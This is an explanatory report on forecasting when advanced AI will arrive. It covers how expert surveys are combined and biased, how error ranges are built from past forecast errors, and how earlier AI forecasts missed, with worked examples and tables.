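These forecasts are hard to reconcile with those from AI Impacts. HLMI includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people, so it should be harder to reach than the panel's AGI, but the median forecast for HLMI is eight years earlier. However, the panel's question requires a commercial product and agreement among the panelists, both of which could take extra time, and it was put to different people. Nobody has asked the same group both questions, so it is unclear how much each difference matters.

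### Doubt and disagreement

A combined forecast can be wide because each person is unsure or because people disagree. In the 2023 survey's fixed-probabilities format, the median answers gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within 5 years and a 90% chance within 50 years. This range reflects the typical uncertainty within one person's forecast. People also differed on the date by which they gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving, with the middle 70% of answers running from 7 to 50 years. This spread between people shows how much the forecast depends on whom one asks.

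Disagreement between experts and the uncertainty within each expert's own forecast are of similar size here. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found the same on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, where each accounts for roughly half of the total variation across all questions. Collecting only a median date from each expert and treating the spread of those dates as the uncertainty would therefore miss about half the variance.

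Some of the spread between people reflects wording, since half the respondents used a different format, but real disagreement is also large. According to Adamczewski, a quarter of respondents gave less than a 1% chance that AI could automate all tasks or occupations by 2048, and another quarter gave more than 60%. For all occupations by 2080 or 2100, answers clustered near zero and near 100%, so an average near the middle would reflect few respondents' views.

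Grace and colleagues also plot a 95% confidence interval around their average curve. It shows only how precisely the survey measured average opinion, though readers can easily mistake it for the uncertainty about the date. The interval was narrower in 2023 than in 2022 because more people answered, even though their views had not converged. Surveying enough people would shrink it almost to nothing but would not remove an error that they all shared.

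### Four ways to combine three forecasts

Suppose three forecasters, A, B and C, give medians of 6, 15 and 60 years. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the odds of arrival within t years be (t/m)², where m is the forecaster's median. Each forecaster then gives a 10% chance of arrival within a third of their median and a 90% chance within three times their median.

| | 10% | 50% | 90% | Chance within 15 years |
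|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 2 years | 6 years | 18 years | 86% |
| Forecaster B | 5 | 15 | 45 | 50% |
| Forecaster C | 20 | 60 | 180 | 6% |
| Arithmetic mean of probabilities | 3.4 | 16.5 | 98 | 47% |
| Median | 5 | 15 | 45 | 50% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 5.8 | 17.5 | 53 | 42% |
| Average of quantiles | 9 | 27 | 81 | 24% |

The arithmetic mean is the average of 86%, 50% and 6%. The median is the middle value, which is always B's here. To find the geometric mean of odds, we convert each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), which gives 6.25, 1 and 0.0625. The cube root of their product is 0.73, which converts back to a probability of 0.73/1.73, or 42%. Averaging quantiles means averaging the years at each probability, so the combined median is (6 + 15 + 60)/3 = 27 years.

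The arithmetic mean produces the widest forecast. Its 90% date is nearly 30 times as far away as its 10% date, compared with nine times for every other rule. Each forecaster's own ratio is also nine, so under the other rules the disagreement between forecasters adds nothing to the relative width. The arithmetic mean is a mixture, like the one for models with different structures, and its variance includes the variance between the forecasters' means. It is suitable when one of the three forecasters may be right and nobody knows which, while the narrower rules make more sense if all three forecasts are imprecise readings of the same evidence.

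The rules also differ in how much an extreme forecast changes the result. If C's median moves from 60 years to 600, the combined chance within 15 years falls from 47% to 45% under the arithmetic mean and stays at 50% under the median. It falls from 42% to 14% under the geometric mean of odds and from 24% to about 0.5% under quantile averaging. These larger drops are appropriate if C has good grounds for near-certainty, but not if C typed a large number carelessly.

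Averaging years does not work with real answers. The mean answer for a 90% chance of HLMI was about 457,000 years, while the median was 50. The geometric mean of odds fails too, because many respondents answer 0% or 100%, and a single 0% makes the combined probability zero unless anyone answered 100%. Adamczewski tried capping the extreme answers first. He found that the arithmetic mean roughly matches the geometric mean of odds if every probability below 10% counts as 10% and every one above 90% counts as 90%. He thought that was too much capping, since the survey asks for dates at 10% and 90%. He chose the median, which gives the same curve whether one combines probabilities or years, but he had "very low" confidence that it was an improvement.

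### When to push the average outwards

Any average lies between the lowest and highest forecasts, but the right answer may lie outside that range. Suppose two people start at 50% and each sees a different piece of evidence that justifies 70%. Each piece multiplies the odds by 7/3, so someone who had seen both would have odds of (7/3)² ≈ 5.4, or a probability of 84%. Averaging the two forecasts gives 70%, the same as if there were only one piece of evidence.

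Forecasters correct for this by raising the average's odds to a power greater than 1, which pushes the probability towards 0 or 1. The right power in the example is 2. If both people had seen the same evidence, it would be 1, and any higher power would make the average overconfident. The correction improved accuracy in geopolitical forecasting tournaments, where participants often knew different things. People who forecast AI mostly look at the same benchmarks, product releases and METR charts, so the case for using it on their forecasts is much weaker.

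The right adjustment also depends on the starting probability. If both people had started at 10% and moved to 30%, each piece of evidence would have multiplied the odds by 3.9, and together they would justify 62%. Squaring the odds of 30% instead gives 16%, which moves the forecast in the wrong direction. The combined forecast should move away from the probability people held before they saw their separate evidence, but for AGI by a given date there is no agreed value for that probability.

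### Weighting people by their record

All four rules count every person equally. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked on risk analysis at Delft, developed a method that gives more weight to people who do well on questions with known answers. It works as follows:

1. Each expert answers perhaps ten or more test questions from the same field. The analyst knows the answers, or soon will, and the experts don't.
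2. For each question, the expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. These divide the possible answers into four ranges, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values.
3. The analyst counts how often the truth fell into each range and calculates the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. This is the calibration score.
4. The analyst multiplies it by an information score, which is higher for narrower distributions. The product is the expert's weight, or zero if the calibration score is below a chosen cutoff.
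5. The combined forecast is the weighted arithmetic mean of the experts' probabilities.

To measure the mismatch, let sᵢ be the share of true values in range i and pᵢ the share that should be there. With N questions, the analyst calculates

2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

and compares it with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. Say one expert's ten true values fall 1, 4, 5 and 0 times into the four ranges. The statistic is 1.5 and the calibration score is 0.68. An overconfident expert with counts of 3, 2, 2 and 3 gets a statistic of 15 and a score of 0.002. Even if the overconfident expert's information score were three times as high, that person would receive less than 1% of the combined weight.

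Test questions about AI exist, but only for the near future. In its 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what the longest time horizon at 80% success would be by the end of that year, and the median answers were 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 hours from superforecasters. It also asked when that horizon would reach eight hours, which the median expert expected by 2030 and the median superforecaster by 2028. AI Impacts has asked about 39 specific tasks, such as folding laundry or building a payment site, but each respondent forecast only four, too few for a useful calibration score.

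More questions wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the score assumes that the outcomes are independent. If AI progresses faster than expected for a year, nearly all the milestones arrive early, and people who always guess early look skilled. Ten AI questions from one year may therefore amount to little more than one test. Skill at short-range questions may also not carry over to AGI. Extending a trend is often enough to predict next year's benchmark score, but the date of AGI depends on whether the trend lasts. Sarma and colleagues' complaint that the field lacks resolved forecasts applies directly to this method. For now, performance weights could remove the most overconfident experts, but they couldn't identify who is best at forecasting decades ahead.

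### Wording and definitions

Critics of expert surveys can point out that answers depend on how the question is asked. In 2023, the combined 50% date for HLMI was 17 years away in the fixed-probabilities format and 34 years away in the fixed-years format. Answers also depend on how AGI is defined. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports a Cybernews survey of 103 researchers, of whom 22% said that AGI already exists. The survey defined AGI as AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, a much looser standard than the Forecasting Research Institute's. The sample is small, but differences between samples can't plausibly explain the gap between a forecast of 2050 and a claim that AGI has already arrived, because the two refer to different things.

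Grace and colleagues respond by assigning formats at random and combining the results, so the combined date doesn't depend on a single wording, though it still depends on which wordings they included. Changes over time are more reliable, because each survey uses nearly the same questions. Even the longer of the two 2023 estimates, 34 years, was shorter than the 2022 estimate of 37 years, which combined both formats. Researchers really had come to expect HLMI sooner, though their new date may still be wrong.

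### Who answers, and whom they listen to

Only 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part, and about 10% replied in 2024. Grace and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates and saw no sign of a large bias. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. This is some evidence that the survey didn't mainly attract people with a cause, but it also means that most answers came from people who had not thought about the question in depth.

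AI Impacts finds its respondents through their publications at particular venues. Frontier AI companies now publish less there, so their staff are probably under-represented, which could skew the results considerably. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found that academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than people at frontier companies. Company staff also differ from the public. In two polls from August 2026, reported in NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*, 91% of Anthropic's staff but only 39% of US adults thought that AI would make a Nobel-worthy discovery by 2030. Online platforms may have unrepresentative participants too. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, from 80,000 Hours, suggests that forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting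 site, are unusually interested in AI.

A representative sample of researchers would accurately measure the profession's opinion, but a minority who have used unreleased AI models might know more than the majority. That minority may also be biased, since they chose to work at companies whose value depends on rapid progress. Publishing each group's forecasts separately, as the Forecasting Research Institute does for experts and superforecasters, at least lets readers see how much the results depend on who is surveyed.

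Large samples also help less if people copy each other or react to the same news. By the formula for correlated forecasts, the 1,714 people who answered the HLMI question in 2023 would be only about as informative as three independent forecasters if the correlation between their errors were 0.3. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023-2026* (2026) finds that prominent forecasters tend to shift their dates together, earlier in 2023 and 2024, later in 2025 and earlier again in 2026. Everyone in the data who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

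Forecasters can move together without herding, since every sensible forecaster should respond in the same direction if a new AI model is much better than expected. Agreement is more worrying when people treat one another's forecasts as evidence. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* asks people to explain how they reached their dates, so that others don't count the same opinion twice. Survey researchers could collect two forecasts from each person, one based only on the person's own reasoning and one that takes other people's views into account. Comparing the two would show how much of the agreement comes from deferring to others.

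### Whether knowing about AI helps

AI researchers are experts in building AI, which is a different skill from forecasting it. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that subject experts have often forecast poorly in other fields, and that their respondents' widely differing answers can't all be close to the truth. But they argue that researchers know the technology and its history well, and that the average of many noisy guesses can still be fairly accurate. Averaging doesn't remove errors that the respondents share, however.

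Superforecasters are a natural comparison for the experts because they have a record of accurate forecasts, though mostly about politics. In a 2022 survey cited by 80,000 Hours, 33 of them gave a median 25% chance of AGI by 2048. The 2026 panel's superforecasters, using a different definition of AGI, put it at about 40% by 2047 once the condition is included. They now expect both AGI and eight-hour horizons slightly earlier than the experts do. Superforecasters are more cautious about takeoff. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study on whether AI might soon make as much progress in two years as it made from 2018 to 2024. Experts in AI forecasting gave this a median chance of 20%, and superforecasters gave it 8%.

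Neither group is consistently more optimistic, so preferring one doesn't shift every forecast earlier or later. Early results on the panel's short-range questions also suggest that both groups expected progress to be slower than it has been. In May 2026, METR measured an 80% time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, close to what each group's median forecaster had expected for the end of the year.

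## Building error bars from past forecast errors

People who state their own uncertainty usually give ranges that are too narrow. Experts do it too, and so do people who have been thoroughly warned about it, as the central-bank economists Reifschneider and Tulip (2017), in *Gauging the Uncertainty of the Economic Outlook Using Historical Forecasting Errors*, point out. A forecaster can rely less on that judgment by measuring how far earlier forecasts missed:

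1. Collect past forecasts of the same kind of quantity, with the date of each forecast and the eventual outcome.
2. Subtract each forecast from its outcome to get the error.
3. Group the errors by lead time, which is how far ahead the forecast looked.
4. In each group, find the size of error that a chosen share of the forecasts stayed within.
5. Put a range of that size around today's forecast for the same lead time.

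Suppose ten forecasts made two years ahead missed by 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 9 and 15 months. Eight of them missed by six months or less, so a rough 80% range for a new two-year forecast is six months either way. With only ten past errors, that range is slightly too narrow. If the new error comes from the same distribution as the old ones, it has an 8/11, or 73%, chance of being no larger than the eighth smallest. Widening the range to nine months either way, the ninth smallest error, raises the chance to 82%.

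The forecaster doesn't need to know why the forecasts missed. Bad data, wrong equations and chance events all contribute to the errors, so the range allows for them. The method's main weakness is that it assumes future errors will resemble past ones.

### The hurricane cone

The US National Hurricane Center has published its forecast cone since 2002. Forecasters predict where a storm's centre will be at eight times over the next five days, draw a circle around each position, and shade the area the circles sweep out along the track. According to the Center's *Definition of the NHC Track Forecast Cone*, each circle is just large enough to contain two-thirds of the Center's official forecast errors from the previous five years, so the 2026 circles use errors from 2021 to 2025.

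| Hours ahead | Radius, Atlantic (nautical miles) | Radius, eastern and central North Pacific |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 25 | 25 |
| 24 | 39 | 37 |
| 48 | 62 | 56 |
| 72 | 95 | 78 |
| 96 | 134 | 106 |
| 120 | 200 | 138 |

The Atlantic radius more than doubles between the third day and the fifth. Forecasters can measure that growth from past errors without deriving it from the physics of storms. The table also shows why the choice of past forecasts matters. Five days ahead, the Atlantic radius is 45% larger than the Pacific one, so pooling the two regions would give a cone that is too narrow for the Atlantic and too wide for the Pacific.

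Every Atlantic storm in a season gets the same circles, however erratic it is. The storm's centre should leave the cone about a third of the time, but a National Hurricane Center official quoted by PreventionWeb said this was surprising people. In 2026 the agency is trying out a cone that contains 90% of the likely tracks and uses ellipses to separate errors in speed from errors in direction, according to Ocean News' *National Hurricane Center to Issue New Forecast Cone Graphics*. If the errors are bell-shaped and equally large in every direction, a circle that contains 90% of them has a radius about 45% larger than one that contains two-thirds.

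Each year, the National Hurricane Center drops the oldest season's errors from its five-year window and adds the newest. This update made the Atlantic cone 4–8% smaller in 2026 than in 2025. A five-year window keeps up with improvements in forecasting, and it provides enough errors because the agency issues many forecasts for every storm.

### The Federal Reserve's error ranges

Economists have far fewer outcomes to learn from, since each year has only one growth rate. The US Federal Reserve therefore uses errors from the past 20 years. It summarizes them by the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error. If the errors follow a bell curve centered on zero, about 68% of them are within one RMSE of zero.

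The Federal Reserve (2026) published these ranges in July, using errors from 2006 to 2025. Each range is meant to contain the outcome about 70% of the time.

| Percentage points either way | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in output (GDP) | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Consumer price inflation | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Short-term interest rate | 0.7 | 1.8 | 2.3 |

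In September, Fed officials' median forecast put unemployment at 4.1% through 2029, according to Reuters' *Fed forecasts see latest hike followed by another before end of year* (2026). Applying the July error range to the forecast for the end of 2028 gives 2.2% to 6.0%, which includes both a boom and a serious recession.

The inflation range is narrower for 2028 than for 2027, although inflation probably doesn't become easier to forecast further ahead. Reifschneider and Tulip found similar irregularities in earlier data and attributed them to the small sample. One rare event can also have a large effect in a 20-year window. Using the errors of 1996 to 2015, for example, amounts to assuming that a financial crisis like that of 2007–2009 happens once every 20 years.

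For a long time, the Fed's own policymakers forecast no more than a year and a half ahead, so their record can't supply errors for longer lead times. To fill that gap, Reifschneider and Tulip added forecasts from the Fed's staff, the Congressional Budget Office, the White House and two private surveys, which they could do because all these forecasters had been about equally accurate. However, pooling them added very little independent evidence, because the forecasters tended to make the same mistakes, with correlations between their errors of 0.85 to 0.98. By the formula for correlated forecasts, six forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.9 are equivalent to only 1.1 independent ones.

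Reifschneider and Tulip also found that the policymakers' forecasts since late 2007 came within one RMSE of the outcome 72% of the time for growth, 78% for unemployment and 75% for inflation. These figures are close to the intended 70%, though the sample contains few independent outcomes.

The policymakers' forecasts differ from each other by much less than past forecasts have missed, so anyone who used that spread to measure uncertainty would be far too confident. The Fed also asks each policymaker whether the current outlook is more or less uncertain than usual, and it publishes the answers next to the ranges.

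### Why not use the errors of a fitted curve

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, note that several studies have found that forecast ranges are too narrow when they are built from residuals, the distances between the data points and the trend line. Residuals are a tempting measure of uncertainty for AI forecasters, who have many trend lines but few resolved forecasts.

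A fitted trend's residuals usually understate its forecast errors. The fitting procedure chooses the line closest to the past data points, so future points, which had no influence on it, will usually lie further away. The modeller has also chosen the type of curve after seeing the data. And residuals come from within the period the data cover, where a slightly wrong slope causes little error. Beyond the last data point, that error grows every year.

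A hindcast avoids most of these problems. The modeller fits the trend using only the data available at some past date, forecasts the later years, and compares the forecasts with what happened. But people who design a hindcast today know which methods have worked since that date. Real forecasters don't have this advantage, which is why Reifschneider and Tulip prefer errors made under what they call "field conditions". Real forecasters could also use information that a model leaves out, so a model's hindcast errors may be larger than the errors those forecasters made.

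The forecast and the outcome have to measure the same thing. US statisticians have changed the definition of GDP several times, for example by adding investment in software. Reifschneider and Tulip adjusted the outcomes so that these changes wouldn't count as forecast errors. AI forecasts have the same problem, since METR's estimates for older AI models changed when it enlarged its test suite.

### A random walk with drift

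Farmer and Lafond wanted error ranges for the cost of individual technologies, most of which have only 10 to 40 years of data. They assumed that all technologies follow the same kind of random process, each with its own speed and amount of noise. This let them pool errors from many technologies and test one formula on all of them.

Their starting point is a random walk with drift. If y is the natural logarithm of a technology's cost, then

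y(next year) = y(this year) + μ + n

where μ is the average yearly change and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. When a technology is improving, μ is negative, because its cost is falling.

An ordinary trend line treats shocks as temporary, so a technology that is above the line this year should be back near it next year. In a random walk, every shock permanently changes the level from which later progress continues, so uncertainty keeps growing even if the forecaster knows μ exactly.

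In practice the forecaster has to estimate μ, which Farmer and Lafond do by averaging the last m yearly changes. The forecast for t years ahead is today's value plus t times that average. It can miss for two reasons:

- **Accumulated shocks.** The next t years bring t independent shocks, each with variance K², so together they have variance tK².
- **A misjudged rate.** The average of m yearly changes has variance K²/m. The forecast multiplies it by t, which multiplies the variance by t² and gives t²K²/m.

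The past shocks that distort the estimated rate are independent of the future ones, so the variances add up. The total is K²A, where

A = t + t²/m

With five years of data, shocks and the misjudged rate contribute equally to A for a five-year forecast. For a 20-year forecast, A is 100, and the misjudged rate contributes 80 of that. With 16 years of data instead of five, A for the 20-year forecast would be 45.

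The forecaster must also estimate K, and an estimate from five yearly changes is imprecise. About one time in five, it will be less than half the true value or more than 1.4 times it. To allow for this, Farmer and Lafond replace the bell curve with Student's t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom, which has thicker tails. With m = 5, an 80% range then extends 1.53 standard deviations either way instead of 1.28.

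Suppose that a technology's performance doubled 2, 4, 4, 2 and 3 times in five successive years. The average is three doublings a year, and K, the standard deviation of the yearly figures, is one doubling. The forecast for three years ahead is nine doublings. A is 3 + 9/5 = 4.8, so the standard deviation of the forecast error is √4.8, or about 2.2 doublings. The 80% range extends 3.4 doublings either side of the forecast.

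A straight line through the same six yearly levels has a typical residual of half a doubling. The textbook formula for extrapolating the line, which allows for an uncertain slope, gives a standard error of 1.1 doublings. This is still only half the random walk's figure, because the formula assumes that shocks fade.

### Thousands of hindcasts

To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond started with cost or price data on 66 technologies, mostly from a database at the Santa Fe Institute. They kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. Most are chemicals, and the rest include transistors, solar panels, wind turbines, television sets and milk. For every possible starting year, they estimated the rate and the noise from the five latest yearly changes and forecast the cost in every later year in the data. This produced 8,212 forecasts, 6,391 of them for 20 years ahead or less.

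The 8,212 forecasts amount to far fewer independent ones. A series of T years yields (T − 6)(T − 5)/2 forecasts, so the 79-year record for US milk supplies 2,701 of them. Forecasts from neighbouring years also share most of their data. Farmer and Lafond found that giving every technology equal weight did not change the results qualitatively. To account for the overlap, they simulated data sets of the same size, made the same forecasts in each, and checked whether the real errors looked like the simulated ones.

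The errors grew with lead time roughly in proportion to A, as the formula predicts. But the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, and Farmer and Lafond firmly rejected the plain random walk after testing it with simulations. They instead let part of each year's shock carry over into the next year's change. With a carry-over of 63%, the model matched the size of the errors at nearly all lead times up to 20 years, and the distribution of the errors was close to Student's t.

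Farmer and Lafond chose the 63% carry-over to fit the errors. Estimating it directly from each technology's data gave an average of only about 25%, but the simulations rejected that value too. They acknowledge that they can't tell whether the model is correctly specified. The carry-over may be compensating for something else the model lacks.

Farmer and Lafond's forecasts became more accurate as they used more years of past data, up to 16 years, the most they tested. If the rates of progress had often changed permanently, the older data would have made the forecasts worse. More than 11 years ahead, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, though few technologies have enough data to test this.

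The way Farmer and Lafond chose technologies probably makes their results look better than they should. They used each technology's whole record to decide whether it was improving, which a forecaster at the time couldn't have done. Technologies that improved for a while and then stalled were therefore more likely to be left out.

Two later studies tested similar methods. In 2018 Lafond, Farmer and others extended the approach to experience curves, in which costs fall with cumulative production instead of with time, and found that it worked reasonably well for 51 products and technologies. In 2017 Lynn Kaack and colleagues found that bell-shaped distributions based on past errors described the uncertainty in the US government's annual energy projections better than the government's own scenarios.

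### Faster technologies are noisier

Farmer and Lafond also found that technologies with faster progress have more noise. A straight-line fit gives

K = 0.02 + 0.76 × (yearly rate of improvement)

where the rate is the yearly fall in the logarithm of cost. They knew of no reason to expect this in advance. Perhaps investors accept more risk for a chance of faster progress, or fast progress amplifies fluctuations.

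The cost of faster-improving technologies in three years is therefore harder to predict, but the date when they reach a given level is roughly as predictable as for slower ones. An error of K in the level corresponds to an error in time of K divided by the yearly rate of improvement. By this formula, that ratio changes little, from 0.96 years for a technology that improves at a rate of 0.1 to 0.78 years for one that improves at a rate of 1.

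Only five of the 53 technologies improve at a rate above 0.12, so these five largely determine the slope of the line.

| Technology | Yearly rate | Noise (K) | Noise divided by rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Hard disk drives | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Transistors | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| Computer memory (DRAM) | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.84 |
| Laser diodes | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.81 |

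### A rough error range for AI

These results can provide a rough error range for METR's time horizon. If the horizon doubles every four months, it doubles three times a year, which is a yearly rate of 3 × ln 2 = 2.08. The straight-line fit then gives yearly noise of about 1.6. With five years of data and a forecast three years ahead, A is 4.8, and the 80% range in logarithms is

1.53 × 1.6 × √4.8 ≈ 5.4

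The horizon could therefore be higher or lower than forecast by a factor of about 215 (e^5.4), which is equivalent to 2.6 years of progress at the forecast rate.

Nine doublings from 12 hours in February 2026 would bring the horizon to about 6,100 hours, or three work-years, in February 2029. The 80% range for February 2029 runs from less than 30 hours to more than 600 work-years.

Forecast errors keep growing the further ahead the forecast looks, so the range for the date of the three-work-year horizon isn't simply 2.6 years either way. The chance that AI has reached that horizon is 10% in mid-2027 and only reaches 90% in late 2034. The random walk therefore produces a long late tail, as other timeline forecasts do.

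The range depends heavily on which of Farmer and Lafond's results one uses. They also fitted a curve in which noise grows less than proportionally with the rate of improvement. This curve fits their data somewhat less well on its own scale, but it implies much less noise for a technology improving as fast as AI.

| Assumption | Yearly noise | 80% range after three years | 80% interval for a three-work-year horizon |
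|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line fit | 1.6 | factor of 215 | mid-2027 to late 2034 |
| Curved fit | 0.86 | factor of 18 | early 2028 to early 2031 |
| Straight-line fit, with 63% carry-over of shocks | 1.6 | factor of 780 | mid-2027 to late 2040 |

All three rows are extrapolations, not measured error ranges for AI. A rate of 2.08 is two and a half times that of DNA sequencing, the fastest technology in the data, so the rows extend the fits far beyond the evidence. They also apply results about costs to a measure of capability. A dollar per kilowatt-hour means the same thing at any price, but Nguyen and Fithian's analysis suggests that a doubling of the time horizon represents more progress at some task lengths than at others.

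The straight-line fit probably gives too much noise, because with a yearly rate of 2.08 and noise of 1.6, the horizon would shrink in about one year in ten. Unlike prices, which can rise again, the best horizon that any AI model has achieved can't fall, except through measurement error. With the curved fit, the horizon would shrink less than once in a hundred years.

On the other hand, the curved fit implies a noise-to-rate ratio of 0.41, lower than that of any of the five fastest technologies. If AI's ratio lay within their range of 0.48 to 0.99, the 80% range for the three-year forecast would extend 1.6 to 3.3 years of progress in either direction. Assuming five years of data is also generous, because METR's estimate of a doubling time near four months covers only the period since 2023. With three years of data, the straight-line fit gives a factor of about 1,600.

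Even the narrower of these ranges is wider than the ranges from trend lines. The linear fit to METR's results in the February reanalysis put a 125-year horizon in July 2032, with a 95% interval 28 months wide. For the same central date, the random walk with the curved fit gives an 80% interval more than five years wide. The difference arises mostly because the trend line treats a year of unusually fast or slow progress as a temporary departure, while the random walk treats it as a lasting gain or loss.

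## How past AI forecasts have missed

The record of errors in AI forecasts is short, and most of it concerns benchmark scores predicted a year or two ahead. It is still the only direct evidence of how far off AI forecasts have been.

### The record

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned one of the first AI forecasting contests in August 2021. Between 60 and 70 people on the forecasting platform Hypermind predicted the best AI score on four benchmarks for each June from 2022 to 2025. Two of the benchmarks are MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level. The other two test video recognition and the classification of images altered to fool the AI.

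In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered 172 questions about threats to humanity. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest surveyed 421 people about what would happen in AI by the end of that year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes them as mostly junior AI professionals. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, making them far more bullish than the researchers who answer AI Impacts' surveys.

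The table also includes forecasts from *AI 2027*, Ajeya Cotra's Bio Anchors report, and the expert panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The oldest entry is from the roboticist Hans Moravec. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes how he predicted human-level AI by comparing computers with the brain.

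| Forecast | Made | Predicted | Happened | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI (Moravec) | 1988 | 2010 | Not by 2026 | At least 16 years too early |
| Yearly growth in effective compute (Bio Anchors) | 2020 | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold | Too low by a factor of 3 |
| MATH, June 2022 (Hypermind) | 2021 | 12.7% | 50.3% | 38 points too low |
| MMLU, June 2022 (Hypermind) | 2021 | 57.1% | 67.5% | 10 points too low |
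| Video recognition, June 2022 (Hypermind) | 2021 | 73.0% | 75.3% | 2 points too low |
| Altered images, June 2022 (Hypermind) | 2021 | 70.4% | 66.6% | 4 points too high |
| Gold at the mathematics olympiad by 2025 (tournament) | 2022 | 2.3% chance (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | Yes, July 2025 | Probability too low |
| Machine-learning research tasks, RE-Bench (AI Digest) | 2024–25 | 1.1 | 1.13 | Almost none |
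| Software fixes, SWE-bench Verified (AI Digest) | 2024–25 | 88% | 80.9% | 7 points too high |
| Cybersecurity, Cybench (AI Digest) | 2024–25 | 62% | 82% | 20 points too low |
| Computer use, OSWorld (AI Digest) | 2024–25 | 60% | 72.6% | 13 points too low |
| Hard mathematics, FrontierMath (AI Digest) | 2024–25 | 40% | 40.7% | Almost none |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (AI Digest) | 2024–25 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too low by a factor of 1.9 |
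| Americans who call technology the top US problem (AI Digest) | 2024–25 | 2% | 0.6% | Too high by a factor of 3 |
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 (*AI 2027*) | 2025 | 85% | 74.5% | 10 points too high |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue, end of 2025 (*AI 2027*) | 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly too low |
| Leading company worth $500 billion (*AI 2027*) | 2025 | June 2025 | October 2025 | 4 months too early |
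| Hard coding, LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, 2026 (expert panel) | By early 2026 | 14% | GPT-5.2 passed this soon after the survey closed | Too low |

The expert panel's median forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro Hard at the end of 2030 was 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded from recent results that the median expert was substantially underestimating AI progress.

### Sudden jumps and slow adjustment

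The largest miss in Steinhardt's contest came from a single result. Forecasters had predicted a record of 12.7% on the MATH benchmark, but Google's Minerva model raised the record from about 7% to 50.3% on the day the question resolved. Had the question resolved a day earlier, the forecast would have been about six points too high. However, they had also predicted 21% for June 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025, so after ten months AI was three years ahead of their forecast.

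Two of the four outcomes in June 2022 fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. If the intervals had been calibrated and the outcomes independent, two or more would fall outside them about one time in twenty. Hypermind's software limited how wide an interval people could enter. That may explain part of the error but doesn't explain all of it, because a forecasting group that Steinhardt hired separately had no such limit and still gave only about a 25% chance of a score above 50.3% by 2026.

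Forecasts for the following year were much better. In *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023), the outcomes were at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better than Steinhardt, while Hypermind's forecasters again predicted far too low a score on MMLU. Steinhardt ranked the tournament's AI experts above its superforecasters, although their forecasts could not be scored until a later deadline.

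On MATH, MMLU, a reading benchmark called QuALITY and the mathematics olympiad, superforecasters had given the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% from domain experts. Yet the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 resolved questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Neither group's typical member beat a rule that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't clearly beat that rule either.

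In the AI Digest survey, some respondents gave 80% intervals as well as single figures. For the five benchmarks, an average of 81% of these intervals contained the outcome, close to the 80% expected from calibrated forecasters. For revenue, only 58% did. More than 100 people gave intervals for each question, but they were all forecasting the same outcome, so the survey provides only seven tests of calibration.

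### How Bio Anchors reached 2050

Cotra's report is the most informative case because later data make it possible to check its inputs separately. She produced the forecast in three steps:

1. **Estimate the requirement.** Cotra asked how much computation it would take to train transformative AI with 2020 algorithms. One anchor was all the computation in animal brains over the course of evolution. Others started from the human brain and assumed that AI would have to learn tasks lasting anything from seconds to years. She weighted the anchors and combined them into a probability distribution for the requirement, R.
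2. **Project the supply.** The effective compute of the largest training run in year t, C(t), is the amount spent, multiplied by the computation a dollar buys and by the efficiency of algorithms relative to 2020.
3. **Compare them.** The probability that transformative AI is affordable by year t is F(t) = P(R ≤ C(t)).

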